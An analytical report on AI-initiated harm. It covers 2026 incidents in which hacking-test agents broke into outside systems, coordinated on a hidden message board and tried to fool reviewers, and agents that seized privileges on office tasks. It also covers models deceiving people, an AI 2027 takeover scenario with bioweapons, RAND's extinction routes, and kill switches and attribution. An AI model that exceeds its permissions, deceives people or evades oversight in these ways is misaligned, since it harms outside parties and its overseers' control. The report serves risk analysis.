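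These tests all involved hacking, but in March 2026 Irregular reported an experiment that used routine office tasks. Agents got round security controls that blocked their work, although nobody had asked them to attack anything. This suggests that agents can turn to hacking unprompted, but the result is simulated and comes from a company that sells AI security, so it is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is in real offices.

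### How the five assumptions fare

The table compares four of these cases with the assumptions of the human-attacker template.

| Assumption | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person forms the harmful aim | Yes | No, OpenAI authorised attacks only on test targets | Partly, Anthropic asked for a break-in at a fictional company | No, AISI set hacking challenges but did not ask for attacks on outsiders |
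| The AI system is a means | Yes, though it did most of the work | No, agents chose the outside target and the route | Partly, Claude pursued the assigned flag but chose real targets | No, an agent tried to use people as its means |
| The baseline is what people can do without the system | Applies to the spies | No human attacker to compare | No human attacker to compare | No human attacker to compare |
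| Attackers are separate and others can deter them | Yes | No, agents pooled their work | Runs were separate, but there was no attacker to deter | There was no human attacker to deter |
| Safeguards stand between the user and the system | Yes, and the spies lied to get past them | No malicious user to block | No malicious user to block | No malicious user to block |

The first assumption fails most clearly in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, but it named the programs they could attack and the flaw they could use. The assumption fails only partly in Anthropic's tests, because a person who says "break in and find the flag" has asked for a break-in. Claude mostly misjudged which computers the request covered.

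The third assumption provides no baseline for the three cases without a human attacker. The incidents are still evidence of what AI systems can do, because a successful break-in proves that a system can break in, whatever its test scores were. In July 2026 Fortune published the argument that the Hugging Face attack itself showed that the models had crossed a capability threshold.

The threshold the attack would satisfy is less obvious. It seems to meet OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, because hundreds of agents broke into a company without human guidance. The Critical threshold requires exploits for many well-protected critical systems, but the agents found new flaws mainly in one software product and at one company.

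The attack also depended on cooperation between agents. METR thinks the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run. A developer that tests one agent at a time could therefore place a model below a threshold that a thousand copies working together would cross.

That cooperation is the main problem for the fourth assumption. OpenAI started the agents as separate runs, but they divided the work, appointed coordinators and passed on their notes. While it was active, one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, because the results would help the others. In one case the organiser made accepting "permadeath" a condition, and the agent decided to go ahead.

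A count of 700 attackers is hard to interpret because most of these agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, so a reason that persuaded one was likely to persuade many. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part in the attack. Seven hundred human criminals would have different skills and motives, and some would probably inform on the rest.

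### The case for operator failure

Many security specialists would call these incidents ordinary negligence. People told AI systems to hack, removed the safeguards that would have stopped them, and failed to isolate the environments where the systems ran. On this reading, it is misleading to say that the AI systems initiated the harm.

Much evidence supports this reading. Every real-world breach described above began in a test whose purpose was to make a model attack something. The models had no classifiers blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic's agents were given false information about their environment, and AISI's had access to the whole internet. Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents under AISI's conditions attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes it admitting that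 the design and configuration of its tests enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

OpenAI also had weeks of warning, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. OpenAI's own chronology is damaging:

- In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another in the shared software store. By 26 May some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both the messages and disallowed internet access.

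- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

- On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked the store offline. Investigators found the next day that agents had gained administrator access to it.

- On 7 July OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a cleaned store and some new restrictions. A new message board appeared the following day.

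OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. OpenAI made a serious mistake by restarting the same kind of test two days after finding that its agents had taken over a shared server. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

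Training also contributed, because OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It gave some agents enough computing budget to run for days and many of them exercises they could not solve. Exercises that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents reason, the more likely they were to join the board.

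Some experimental evidence supports the sceptics. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Such a large drop suggests that the set-up was to blame.

### What operator failure leaves unexplained

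Operator failure explains why the attacks were possible, why they happened in hacking tests, and why nobody stopped them sooner. It also shows who should have prevented them. OpenAI's errors let the agents reach Hugging Face, but the agents chose to attack it, and operator failure does not explain why an agent would do so after noting that it had no permission.

The agents' responses also varied in ways that the set-up alone does not explain. One agent on OpenAI's message board refused to join an attack that most of its peers joined. Opus 4.7 kept going when it recognised a real system, while Anthropic's newer research model stopped. These are anecdotes, and the exercises were not identical, but they show that permissive conditions did not force every agent to attack. AISI's simulation is better evidence because it put two models through the same kind of test and got rates of 29.2% and 6.3%,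 a difference that must come at least partly from the models.

Agents also behaved this way on tasks that did not ask them to hack and were much closer to an office worker's requests than an ExploitGym exercise is. On 8 May, two months before the attack, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet to complete. The task relied on online files that the agent could not open, and it tried to break through the software store to reach the internet. Another agent had to change the time on a social media post, but the site's interface did not allow this. The agent found that its browser had excessive privileges, gave itself full control of the machine, and changed the time directly.

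OpenAI admits that it rewarded this behaviour. The agent that changed the post received a positive reward, and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. A sceptic can fairly call this a failure by the operator, but it produced a model that tends to break rules when a task gets difficult, and the model keeps that tendency in its next task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

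The hundredfold reduction can be read in the same way. It shows that better instructions and software can suppress the tendency, which is good news for customers, but not that the tendency was absent. A driver who speeds only on roads without cameras still has a habit of speeding, although cameras may be the most practical remedy.

One of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the post, offered a simpler explanation, that the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that talking to one another, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do that. This probably explains much of what happened, but it fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for others. OpenAI's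 training in collaboration may explain why they did this, though METR did not have the scope to investigate it.

The investigators did not find evidence of an AI system with a secret long-term plan, and none of these explanations requires one. AI-initiated harm requires only that an AI system choose a harmful means that nobody directed it to use, as the agents did at Hugging Face. The operator-failure reading is therefore right about responsibility but incomplete about causes, since OpenAI can be fully to blame for an attack it did not order.

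### Why the counts are not rates for products

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about 0.004%, and AISI's 10 out of 122 are about 8%. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, mostly because the organisations set up and counted their tests differently. Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI deliberately provided that access and chose challenges that encouraged attacks. Neither rate is therefore a good estimate of the probability that an ordinary AI agent will attack someone.

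The Hugging Face figures are even less suitable. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took part, which is a small percentage. Among agents that had spent time on the message board, more than 90% took part. Neither figure is the chance that an agent attacks, because the agents influenced one another. If the first agent had not thought of using folder names to communicate, there might have been far fewer attackers, or the others might have gathered on an earlier board that some agents had set up elsewhere in the store.

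Deployed products also operate under very different conditions. Their developers normally keep the classifiers on, and most users don't ask for hacking. Some of the agents at OpenAI had computing budgets far beyond what its customers can buy. OpenAI reports that its production safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it rechecked. These are the company's own preliminary results. They concern known attacks, so they are weaker evidence about new ones.

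The real number of incidents could also be higher than the published counts. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed Claude breaking in. Customers run agents on their own computers, where developers may not be searching the records for intrusions. A rate for deployed products would also have left out the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

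## Whether an AI system could acquire weapons on its own initiative

The agents in the 2026 incidents broke into computers, but none of them targeted weapons. Public discussion tends to treat weapons and runaway AI systems separately. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about two paths to catastrophe: people weaponising very powerful AI and people losing control of it. A weapon that an AI system seeks for its own purposes falls under both, which is partly why it fits so awkwardly into OpenAI's risk categories.

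There seems to be no public case of an AI system acquiring a mass-casualty weapon. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, reported that nobody had yet confirmed a real incident of that kind. The attacks that came to light from July onwards involved break-ins and software containing hidden malicious code. The case for concern therefore depends on arguments, scenarios and a few smaller incidents relevant to individual steps in acquiring a weapon.

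### Five premises

The argument that an AI system might acquire such a weapon on its own initiative needs five premises:

1. The system has an aim that a weapon would serve.
2. It can plan the acquisition, probably over weeks or months.
3. It can get the physical work done, by people or by machines.
4. Nobody stops it before it finishes.
5. The result would leave it better placed to pursue its aim.

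Here, acquiring a weapon includes making, buying or stealing one, or taking control of one that someone else built. The fifth premise concerns motive more than ability. A system that reasoned badly might acquire a weapon that ruined its own plans, as people sometimes do.

The five premises are not independent. A system that can plan a months-long project is probably also good at finding helpers and hiding its tracks. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each premise had a 50% chance of being true. If they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 3%. If a single underlying ability determined whether the second, third and fourth were all true or all false, the chance would be 12.5%.

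### Why a system might want a weapon

The first premise can hold even if nobody gives an AI system a murderous aim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom made the classic argument that almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. His best-known example is a system that makes paperclips and ends up turning all available matter into them, including people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods would produce a superhuman system with aims nobody chose, and that humanity would not survive its pursuit of them.

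The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out a similar argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith argues that if their objectives are wrong, some of them will seek power because it helps with nearly any objective. He puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden explosion in AI abilities or on one actor dominating the world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his argument into steps, ending with the claims that this power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

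None of Carlsmith's steps requires a weapon. A system could gain power through money, computing resources or official positions of trust, and most of these are easier to get than a pathogen and have far more uses. Killing people would also remove those who supply what the system needs. A weapon becomes attractive only if people obstruct the system and it can manage without them, or if it can use the weapon as a threat.

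The agents in the Hugging Face attack gained unauthorized access because it might help them pass a test, which supports the general argument on a small scale. The attack is much weaker evidence that an AI system would acquire weapons, because a stolen login is useful for thousands of tasks and a biological weapon for almost none.

### The weapon in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which seeking power leads an AI system to acquire weapons. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, a system that likes succeeding at tasks and treats most rules as annoying constraints. The company lets Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 by accumulating power and eliminating threats.

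AI 2027 describes a scenario in which an AI system called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup by late 2027, but people could probably still switch it off. Instead, it gives excellent advice, trades favours and gains more autonomy. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the leading Chinese system tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries open special economic zones where AI systems plan the factories. Human workers follow Agent-5's instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

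The two systems have meanwhile agreed to support each other against the humans. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), by the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, quotes the passage describing the final attack, which comes in mid-2030. By then a single system, Consensus-1, controls the world and finds the remaining people an impediment. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones hunt down the survivors.

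In this story, the weapon comes last, after robots have replaced the human workers, so the system doesn't have to trick anyone into making a pathogen while it still depends on people. The plot also relies very little on superhuman persuasion. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

A detailed scenario can show that the five premises are compatible, but the detail doesn't make them likely, because each added event is another that might not happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as one of many possible futures and admit that their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. They also assume a system far beyond human geniuses in every field by mid-2028. If the system were weaker, several steps would have to be argued for separately.

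### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published a study that started from the opposite expectation. Michael Vermeer, who led it, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

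The first of the three routes they examined was nuclear war. An AI system might gain influence over nuclear weapons because a government put it in the chain of decisions, because it deceived the people in charge, or because it took control without authorisation. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they expected some people to survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route.

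The RAND team was more worried about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of those infected would still leave more than 800,000 people alive if it reached everyone, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could probably come closer to 100%, but the AI system would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

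The third route was climate change. Warming from carbon dioxide would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that persist for centuries, and a few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

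In all three cases, they concluded, an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

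The study is good evidence that killing everyone is hard, but it has much less bearing on whether an AI system could acquire a weapon that kills a hundred thousand people. A pathogen that failed to reach remote islands would count as a failure in RAND's analysis even if it caused one of the worst disasters in history. The first of the four conditions, the objective of killing everyone, also applies only to extinction. A system trying to disable one army or frighten one government would not need it.

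The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that people who take power by force seldom kill the whole population. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million. The group argues that once an AI system had control, it could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

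The Dutch example is less helpful than it looks, because the bombers belonged to an army that had already invaded. An AI system that threatened people with a hidden pathogen would have to prove it had one, and so give up its concealment. Still, the objection weakens RAND's fourth condition, because a system that ruled over survivors could make them run its power stations and wouldn't have to operate without people.

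### Skill, materials and machines

The most common objection to the third premise is that an AI system cannot do physical work itself. Making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Most of the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial failed at its core tasks even with equipment, materials and chatbots. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to make an anthrax weapon failed despite its money and trained scientists.

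Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this objection. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and earlier efforts to document the steps for producing a contagious virus. An amateur who could get that far with written guidance might get further with a model that answers follow-up questions.

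Explosives differ from viruses, and we can infer little from one successful bomber about how many others failed. More importantly, the bomber was determined and did the physical work himself. Better instructions narrow the gap between a novice and an expert, but an AI system acting on its own initiative would still need someone to follow them.

A system that needed such a person would have reason to choose a skilled one, since an unskilled helper would probably make mistakes in the laboratory and might not notice them. But a skilled helper would also be more likely to recognise what he was making. Dividing the work among several specialists would show each of them less of the whole, but it would add more people who might become suspicious, and someone or something would have to combine their work.

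Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI system could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people for whatever it needed. The hacking has become more credible since the group wrote this in 2025, because agents have now broken into several companies. But a supplier of dangerous materials can still refuse an anonymous customer who is able to pay, and so far no known incident has involved an agent getting past such a check.

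Robots might eventually do the work instead of people. RAND's extinction study holds that an AI system would need either human assistance or generally capable robots, and the Existential Risk Observatory suspects such robots may not be far off. Separately, RAND warns policymakers that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also expects robots to do more good than harm in most contexts, and recommends applying existing safety practices for software-controlled machines.

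Automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that customers order remotely, would reduce the need for skilled lab workers, but staff still stock and repair the machines and decide which orders to accept. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes a model that somebody has already connected to the equipment, so it does not address how an AI system would overcome its dependence on people.

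### When people are the means

An AI system that hires or deceives people to acquire weapons reverses the roles assumed in human-attacker threat models, because the system has the aim and uses people who may not know what that aim is.

Helpers can differ greatly in what they know. A fanatic might share the system's aim of destroying a city and know that the system is giving the orders. A courier might know only that a client wants a parcel moved. A laboratory technician might believe that the client is a vaccine company. An official might know that he is dealing with an AI system and grant it access because its earlier advice was good. Only the fanatic has the malicious intent that analysts normally look for, so a background check on the other three would find nothing.

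A system that could disguise the purpose of a task would not need unusual persuasive skill to recruit most of these people. Persuading someone to deliver a parcel is much easier than persuading them to help with mass murder.

There is some evidence that models will try to trick people into helping them. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model asked a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. In the UK institute's live tests, Mythos 5 went further and, without anyone suggesting it, tried to trick a software developer into accepting harmful code, but the developer refused.

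Both attempts involved a small favour that could be done on a computer. The developer refused, so deception can fail even in the domain where models are strongest. We can't infer from either case whether an agent could keep several people working for months on a physical project, where deliveries go missing and helpers talk to each other.

A gradual loss of human oversight may matter more than deception. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence, and found that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators read the outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority they never meant to give. An agent may end up controlling a good deal this way without deceiving anyone.

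### Weapons a system already controls

An AI system could do harm without a laboratory if people had already connected it to something dangerous. In the first of RAND's three nuclear cases, a government deliberately puts an AI system in the chain of decisions. The militaries in *AI 2027* similarly remove people from decision-making. In a RAND exercise scenario, an AI system controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

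Bollinger and colleagues distinguish two threat models. The first is a power-seeking agent that escapes and gathers resources by itself. In June 2026, they thought this required abilities that existing systems had not fully demonstrated, though the gap was narrowing rapidly. The second is an agent that an institution has legitimately deployed and that optimises beyond its intended limits. This requires only abilities that systems already have, so they would give it priority in near-term detection.

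As an example, they report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division was assigned a routine bug fix. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent used permissions it already had in a way that nobody had asked for, but it did not acquire anything.

The same failure in a weapons system or a chemical plant could kill people without the agent needing to find money, materials or helpers. This would be AI-initiated harm, though "acquisition" hardly describes it. Of the routes in the literature, this one seems the most plausible for systems like today's because it avoids the hardest premise. People also have the most direct control over it, since the agent can misuse only what they have connected to it.

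### Staying undetected

Other people have time to notice a project that lasts for months. But Somani and colleagues report that researchers have found warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and that these behaviors could help more capable models evade oversight. They add that models may behave differently in tests, so a developer could miss these tendencies before release.

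The Hugging Face attack offers mixed evidence. The agents were conspicuous, and Hugging Face cut them off within days, but OpenAI had misread the earlier warnings and was slow to recognise that the agents were its own.

An escaped agent would also need computers to run on. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the reasoning of the most capable models passes through a small number of cloud providers, and they consider traffic to those providers the most reliable place to look for an unauthorized agent. Monitoring this traffic would be less useful if capable agents could run on ordinary local machines, and the cloud providers who can see it are mostly not looking for such agents.

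### What the system would be left with

Even an undetected system would have a reason to delay an attack. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and people to fit them. In The Sociable's account of the RAND report, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once a pandemic had killed enough people. A system that understood this and aimed to keep running would have to wait until machines could do the maintenance. This is one of the reasons that the robots come before the pathogen in *AI 2027*.

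The argument is weaker for a system whose aim doesn't require its own survival. A system that had acquired the goal of destroying an enemy's cities could achieve that goal even if it lost power a week later. RAND's fourth condition applies to extinction because the system would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed, which a single attack would not require.

Buterin questions whether the biological attack in *AI 2027* would work. He argues that Kokotajlo and colleagues give the leading system godlike abilities by 2030 but leave everyone else's defences roughly where they are. He expects cleaner air to cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of about 4, rapid testing by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Each measles case infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so dividing by 18 would bring the figure to one or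 below, and outbreaks would die out. Constant genetic monitoring of the environment would also make a "quiet" pathogen much harder to hide.

These numbers are rough guesses, and Buterin calls his arguments speculative. The numbers also apply to defences that people would have to install in most of the world's buildings. He replies that if one AI system can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best system can surely install the lamps and filters.

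In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that real events would be messier than his scenario, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He agrees that a friendly rival system could foil any particular attack, but his main objection is that there may be no friendly system. If the leading systems are all misaligned, those same systems would be developing the filters and tests, and could quietly neglect any defences that would get in their way. He also fears that a friendly system six months behind would lose.

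Tom Davidson, replying to him, thinks that six months may not matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to build. He adds that developers might catch a system that kept failing to suggest obvious defences, at least if they compared its suggestions with lists from human experts. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about whether defenders would act in time. He asks why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

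Much of this disagreement depends on how many capable systems there are and whether any of them is on people's side. In *AI 2027* one American company, OpenBrain, dominates. At the start of 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals that are only a month behind. More competitors would make it more likely that at least one system is trustworthy, but they might not help if every company trained its systems in much the same way. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the exchange with Kokotajlo, thinks several misaligned superhuman systems would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. A third commenter thinks one of them might get a better deal by siding with humans against the others, though it is hard to see how people could enforce such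 a bargain.

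## Likelihood, deterrence and safeguards when the attacker is not a person

The five premises describe how one AI system might come to acquire a weapon, but anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention also needs to know how often such attempts will happen. For human attackers, an analyst can split expected harm into four factors:

Expected harm = N × a × s × d

N is the number of possible initiators, a is the chance that each makes an attempt in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average damage from a success. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 1,000 violent extremists, each with a 1% chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeds, killing an average of 50 people. The expected toll is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 50, or 50 deaths a year.

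An uplift trial provides evidence only about s. If an AI system doubled s and the other factors stayed the same, the expected toll would rise to 100 deaths. But the other factors might change, since people who think they can succeed are more likely to try.

### Where the figures for terrorism come from

Terrorism researchers estimate these factors from records of past attacks. The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compiled largely from news reports, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Dividing the recorded attempts by an estimate of how many people belong to violent groups gives a rough value for a. The share of attempts that succeed gives s, though this estimate is probably too high because plots that collapse early seldom reach the news. Death tolls give d. The method works much less well for weapons of mass destruction. Cases like Aum Shinrikyo's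 sarin attack are too rare to yield a reliable rate, so analysts have to use their judgement.

These records don't show how often AI systems will initiate harm. The value of *a* for people reflects their hatreds and ideologies, their fear of prison, and the friends who talk them out of attacking. The database also counts only intentional violence by people or groups outside governments, so it would omit the booking agent's break-in even if such break-ins were common.

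It is also unclear what unit should replace the person. A company might run one model as 1,000 copies that complete a million tasks a week, so N could be 1, 1,000 or a million. Any of these would work if a were defined to match, but nobody can convert a yearly rate per person into a rate per task. Even for a single model, a isn't fixed, since OpenAI cut the rate of outside attacks a hundredfold by changing the set-up. Only d still applies fairly well, because a given pathogen is equally deadly whoever releases it.

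Researchers have begun to count misbehaviour by AI systems directly. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of chatbot conversations. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose almost fivefold over that period, though some of the rise may come from growth in use. The incidents amount to about 0.4% of the transcripts, but this is a poor estimate of how often AI systems initiate harm, because people are more likely to share conversations that alarmed them and scheming doesn't always cause harm.

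Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, concedes that no quantitative model or reference class supports any such number, including his own. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two sceptics of environmental doom are equally distrustful of precise figures for catastrophe but much less worried. Both sides are right that the figures are subjective, but the lack of a measured rate is not evidence that the true rate is low or high.

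### A thousand attackers and a thousand copies

The formula gives an average, which can hide large differences between threats. Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of making an attempt and decide independently. The expected number of attempts is 10, and the actual number will fall between 4 and 16 about 96% of the time. The chance of 100 or more attempts is less than one in 10^60, so a government could safely ignore it.

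Now suppose the 1,000 attackers are copies of one model and would all attack in a certain situation. There is a 1% chance that this situation arises, and if it does, it arises for all of them. The expected number of attempts is again 10, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000.

The table also includes a case between these extremes, in which the triggering situation again has a 1% chance of arising. Each copy has a 60% chance of attacking if the situation arises and about a 0.4% chance if it doesn't.

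| Attackers | Expected attempts | Usual outcome | Outcome if triggered | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 4 to 16 | No shared trigger | Less than 1 in 10^60 |
| Partly dependent copies | 10 | About 4 | About 600 | 1% |
| Fully dependent copies | 10 | None | 1,000 | 1% |

Real agents' actions are partly correlated. Copies of a model share their weights and training, but they receive different tasks, see different information and produce somewhat random outputs. They can also influence one another. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after a few had started it, though at least one refused.

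Even weak dependence matters when there are many attackers. If ρ is the correlation between any two attackers' decisions, n is the number of attackers and p is each one's chance of making an attempt, then:

Variance of the number of attempts = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 attackers and a 1% chance each, the standard deviation is about 3 if the attackers are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32. Human attackers are not fully independent either. Nineteen men carried out the September 11 hijackings together, but somebody had to recruit each of them.

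Safety tests also provide weaker evidence about copies of a model, because the copies tend to behave alike. If 1,000 independent attackers all pass up a chance to attack, a tester can be 95% confident that the attack rate in that situation is below about 0.3%. The same result from 1,000 copies of a model mainly shows that this test doesn't trigger an attack, so the developer would learn more by varying the situation than by repeating it.

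The same expected number of attempts can mean more expected harm if they happen at the same time. Police and hospitals that can cope with ten attacks a year might be overwhelmed by 1,000 in a week, in which case d would rise with the number of attackers. On the other hand, a developer that finds a harmful disposition can retrain the model and replace every copy it controls, whereas a government has to deter or arrest 1,000 criminals individually.

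### Deterrence without fear of prison

Threats of punishment deter people who have something to lose. A human attacker may fear prison, disgrace or death, and even one willing to die may care what happens to his family or cause. An AI agent has no savings to confiscate and no body to imprison. Its run will end when the task does, and some of the agents at OpenAI agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs early.

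An agent can still respond to the prospect of failing its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face believed that a reviewer would disqualify cheats, and hundreds of them responded by looking for ways to fool the reviewer. The threat of detection discourages an attack only if hiding the attack looks harder to the agent than doing without it.

Outsiders therefore have to put pressure on the agent through its developer, which, unlike the agent, has money and a reputation to lose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has also agreed to give four outside evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems, partly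 to meet commitments under an accord with the White House. Such pressure can make a developer more careful, but only if courts and customers can reach it.

Developers can use training to discourage misbehaviour by the model itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI issued in September 2026. They advise developers to clean up training data so that models earn no reward for exploiting flaws in a task, and to penalise models that try. The automated graders that score a model should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, because the model might otherwise learn to leave evidence of misbehaviour out of it.

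Training can change what a model tends to do, whereas the threat of prison only discourages criminals from acting on their wishes. Training is therefore potentially more powerful, but it is also less reliable, because nobody can be sure what the model has learned. Christiano reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

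A developer can also cut off an agent's access to the model that runs it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes OpenAI's Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identification number and checks it when the job requests output from a model. If someone stops the job, the model stops generating output for it within 35 seconds, whether or not the agent would obey an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other software may keep running, and that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent test results.

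Control Room can't stop a copy that runs on somebody else's computers, and the developer can't switch that copy off. Protecting model weights from human thieves therefore also helps against AI-initiated harm. So does preventing distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the new model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. OpenAI tested how often attackers could extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is valuable for such training. On average, 54% of attacks got past the first set of safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, but only 0.2% succeeded against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This was an internal test, so outside attackers may do better.

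### Attribution

Punishing an attacker, suing a developer and cutting off a model all require working out who or what was behind the attack. Analysts usually recognise human groups by their motives, habits and resources. As Bollinger and colleagues point out, the standard methods assume human motives, timescales and limits on thought and organisation, but an autonomous agent may have none of these.

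In interviews, specialists suggested two better signs that an AI system is acting on its own. It does far more than a task requires, or it applies the skill of a state's hackers to a trivial objective. The Hugging Face attack fits the second description, since hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test. Speed is less informative because people can imitate machine-paced activity with simple software, and spies who direct an AI agent, as in the GTG-1002 campaign, also attack at machine speed.

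An investigator may be able to tell that an AI system carried out an attack, but not whether a person ordered it. A government that assumed every sophisticated attack had a human sponsor might retaliate against a rival state for an attack that no state had ordered.

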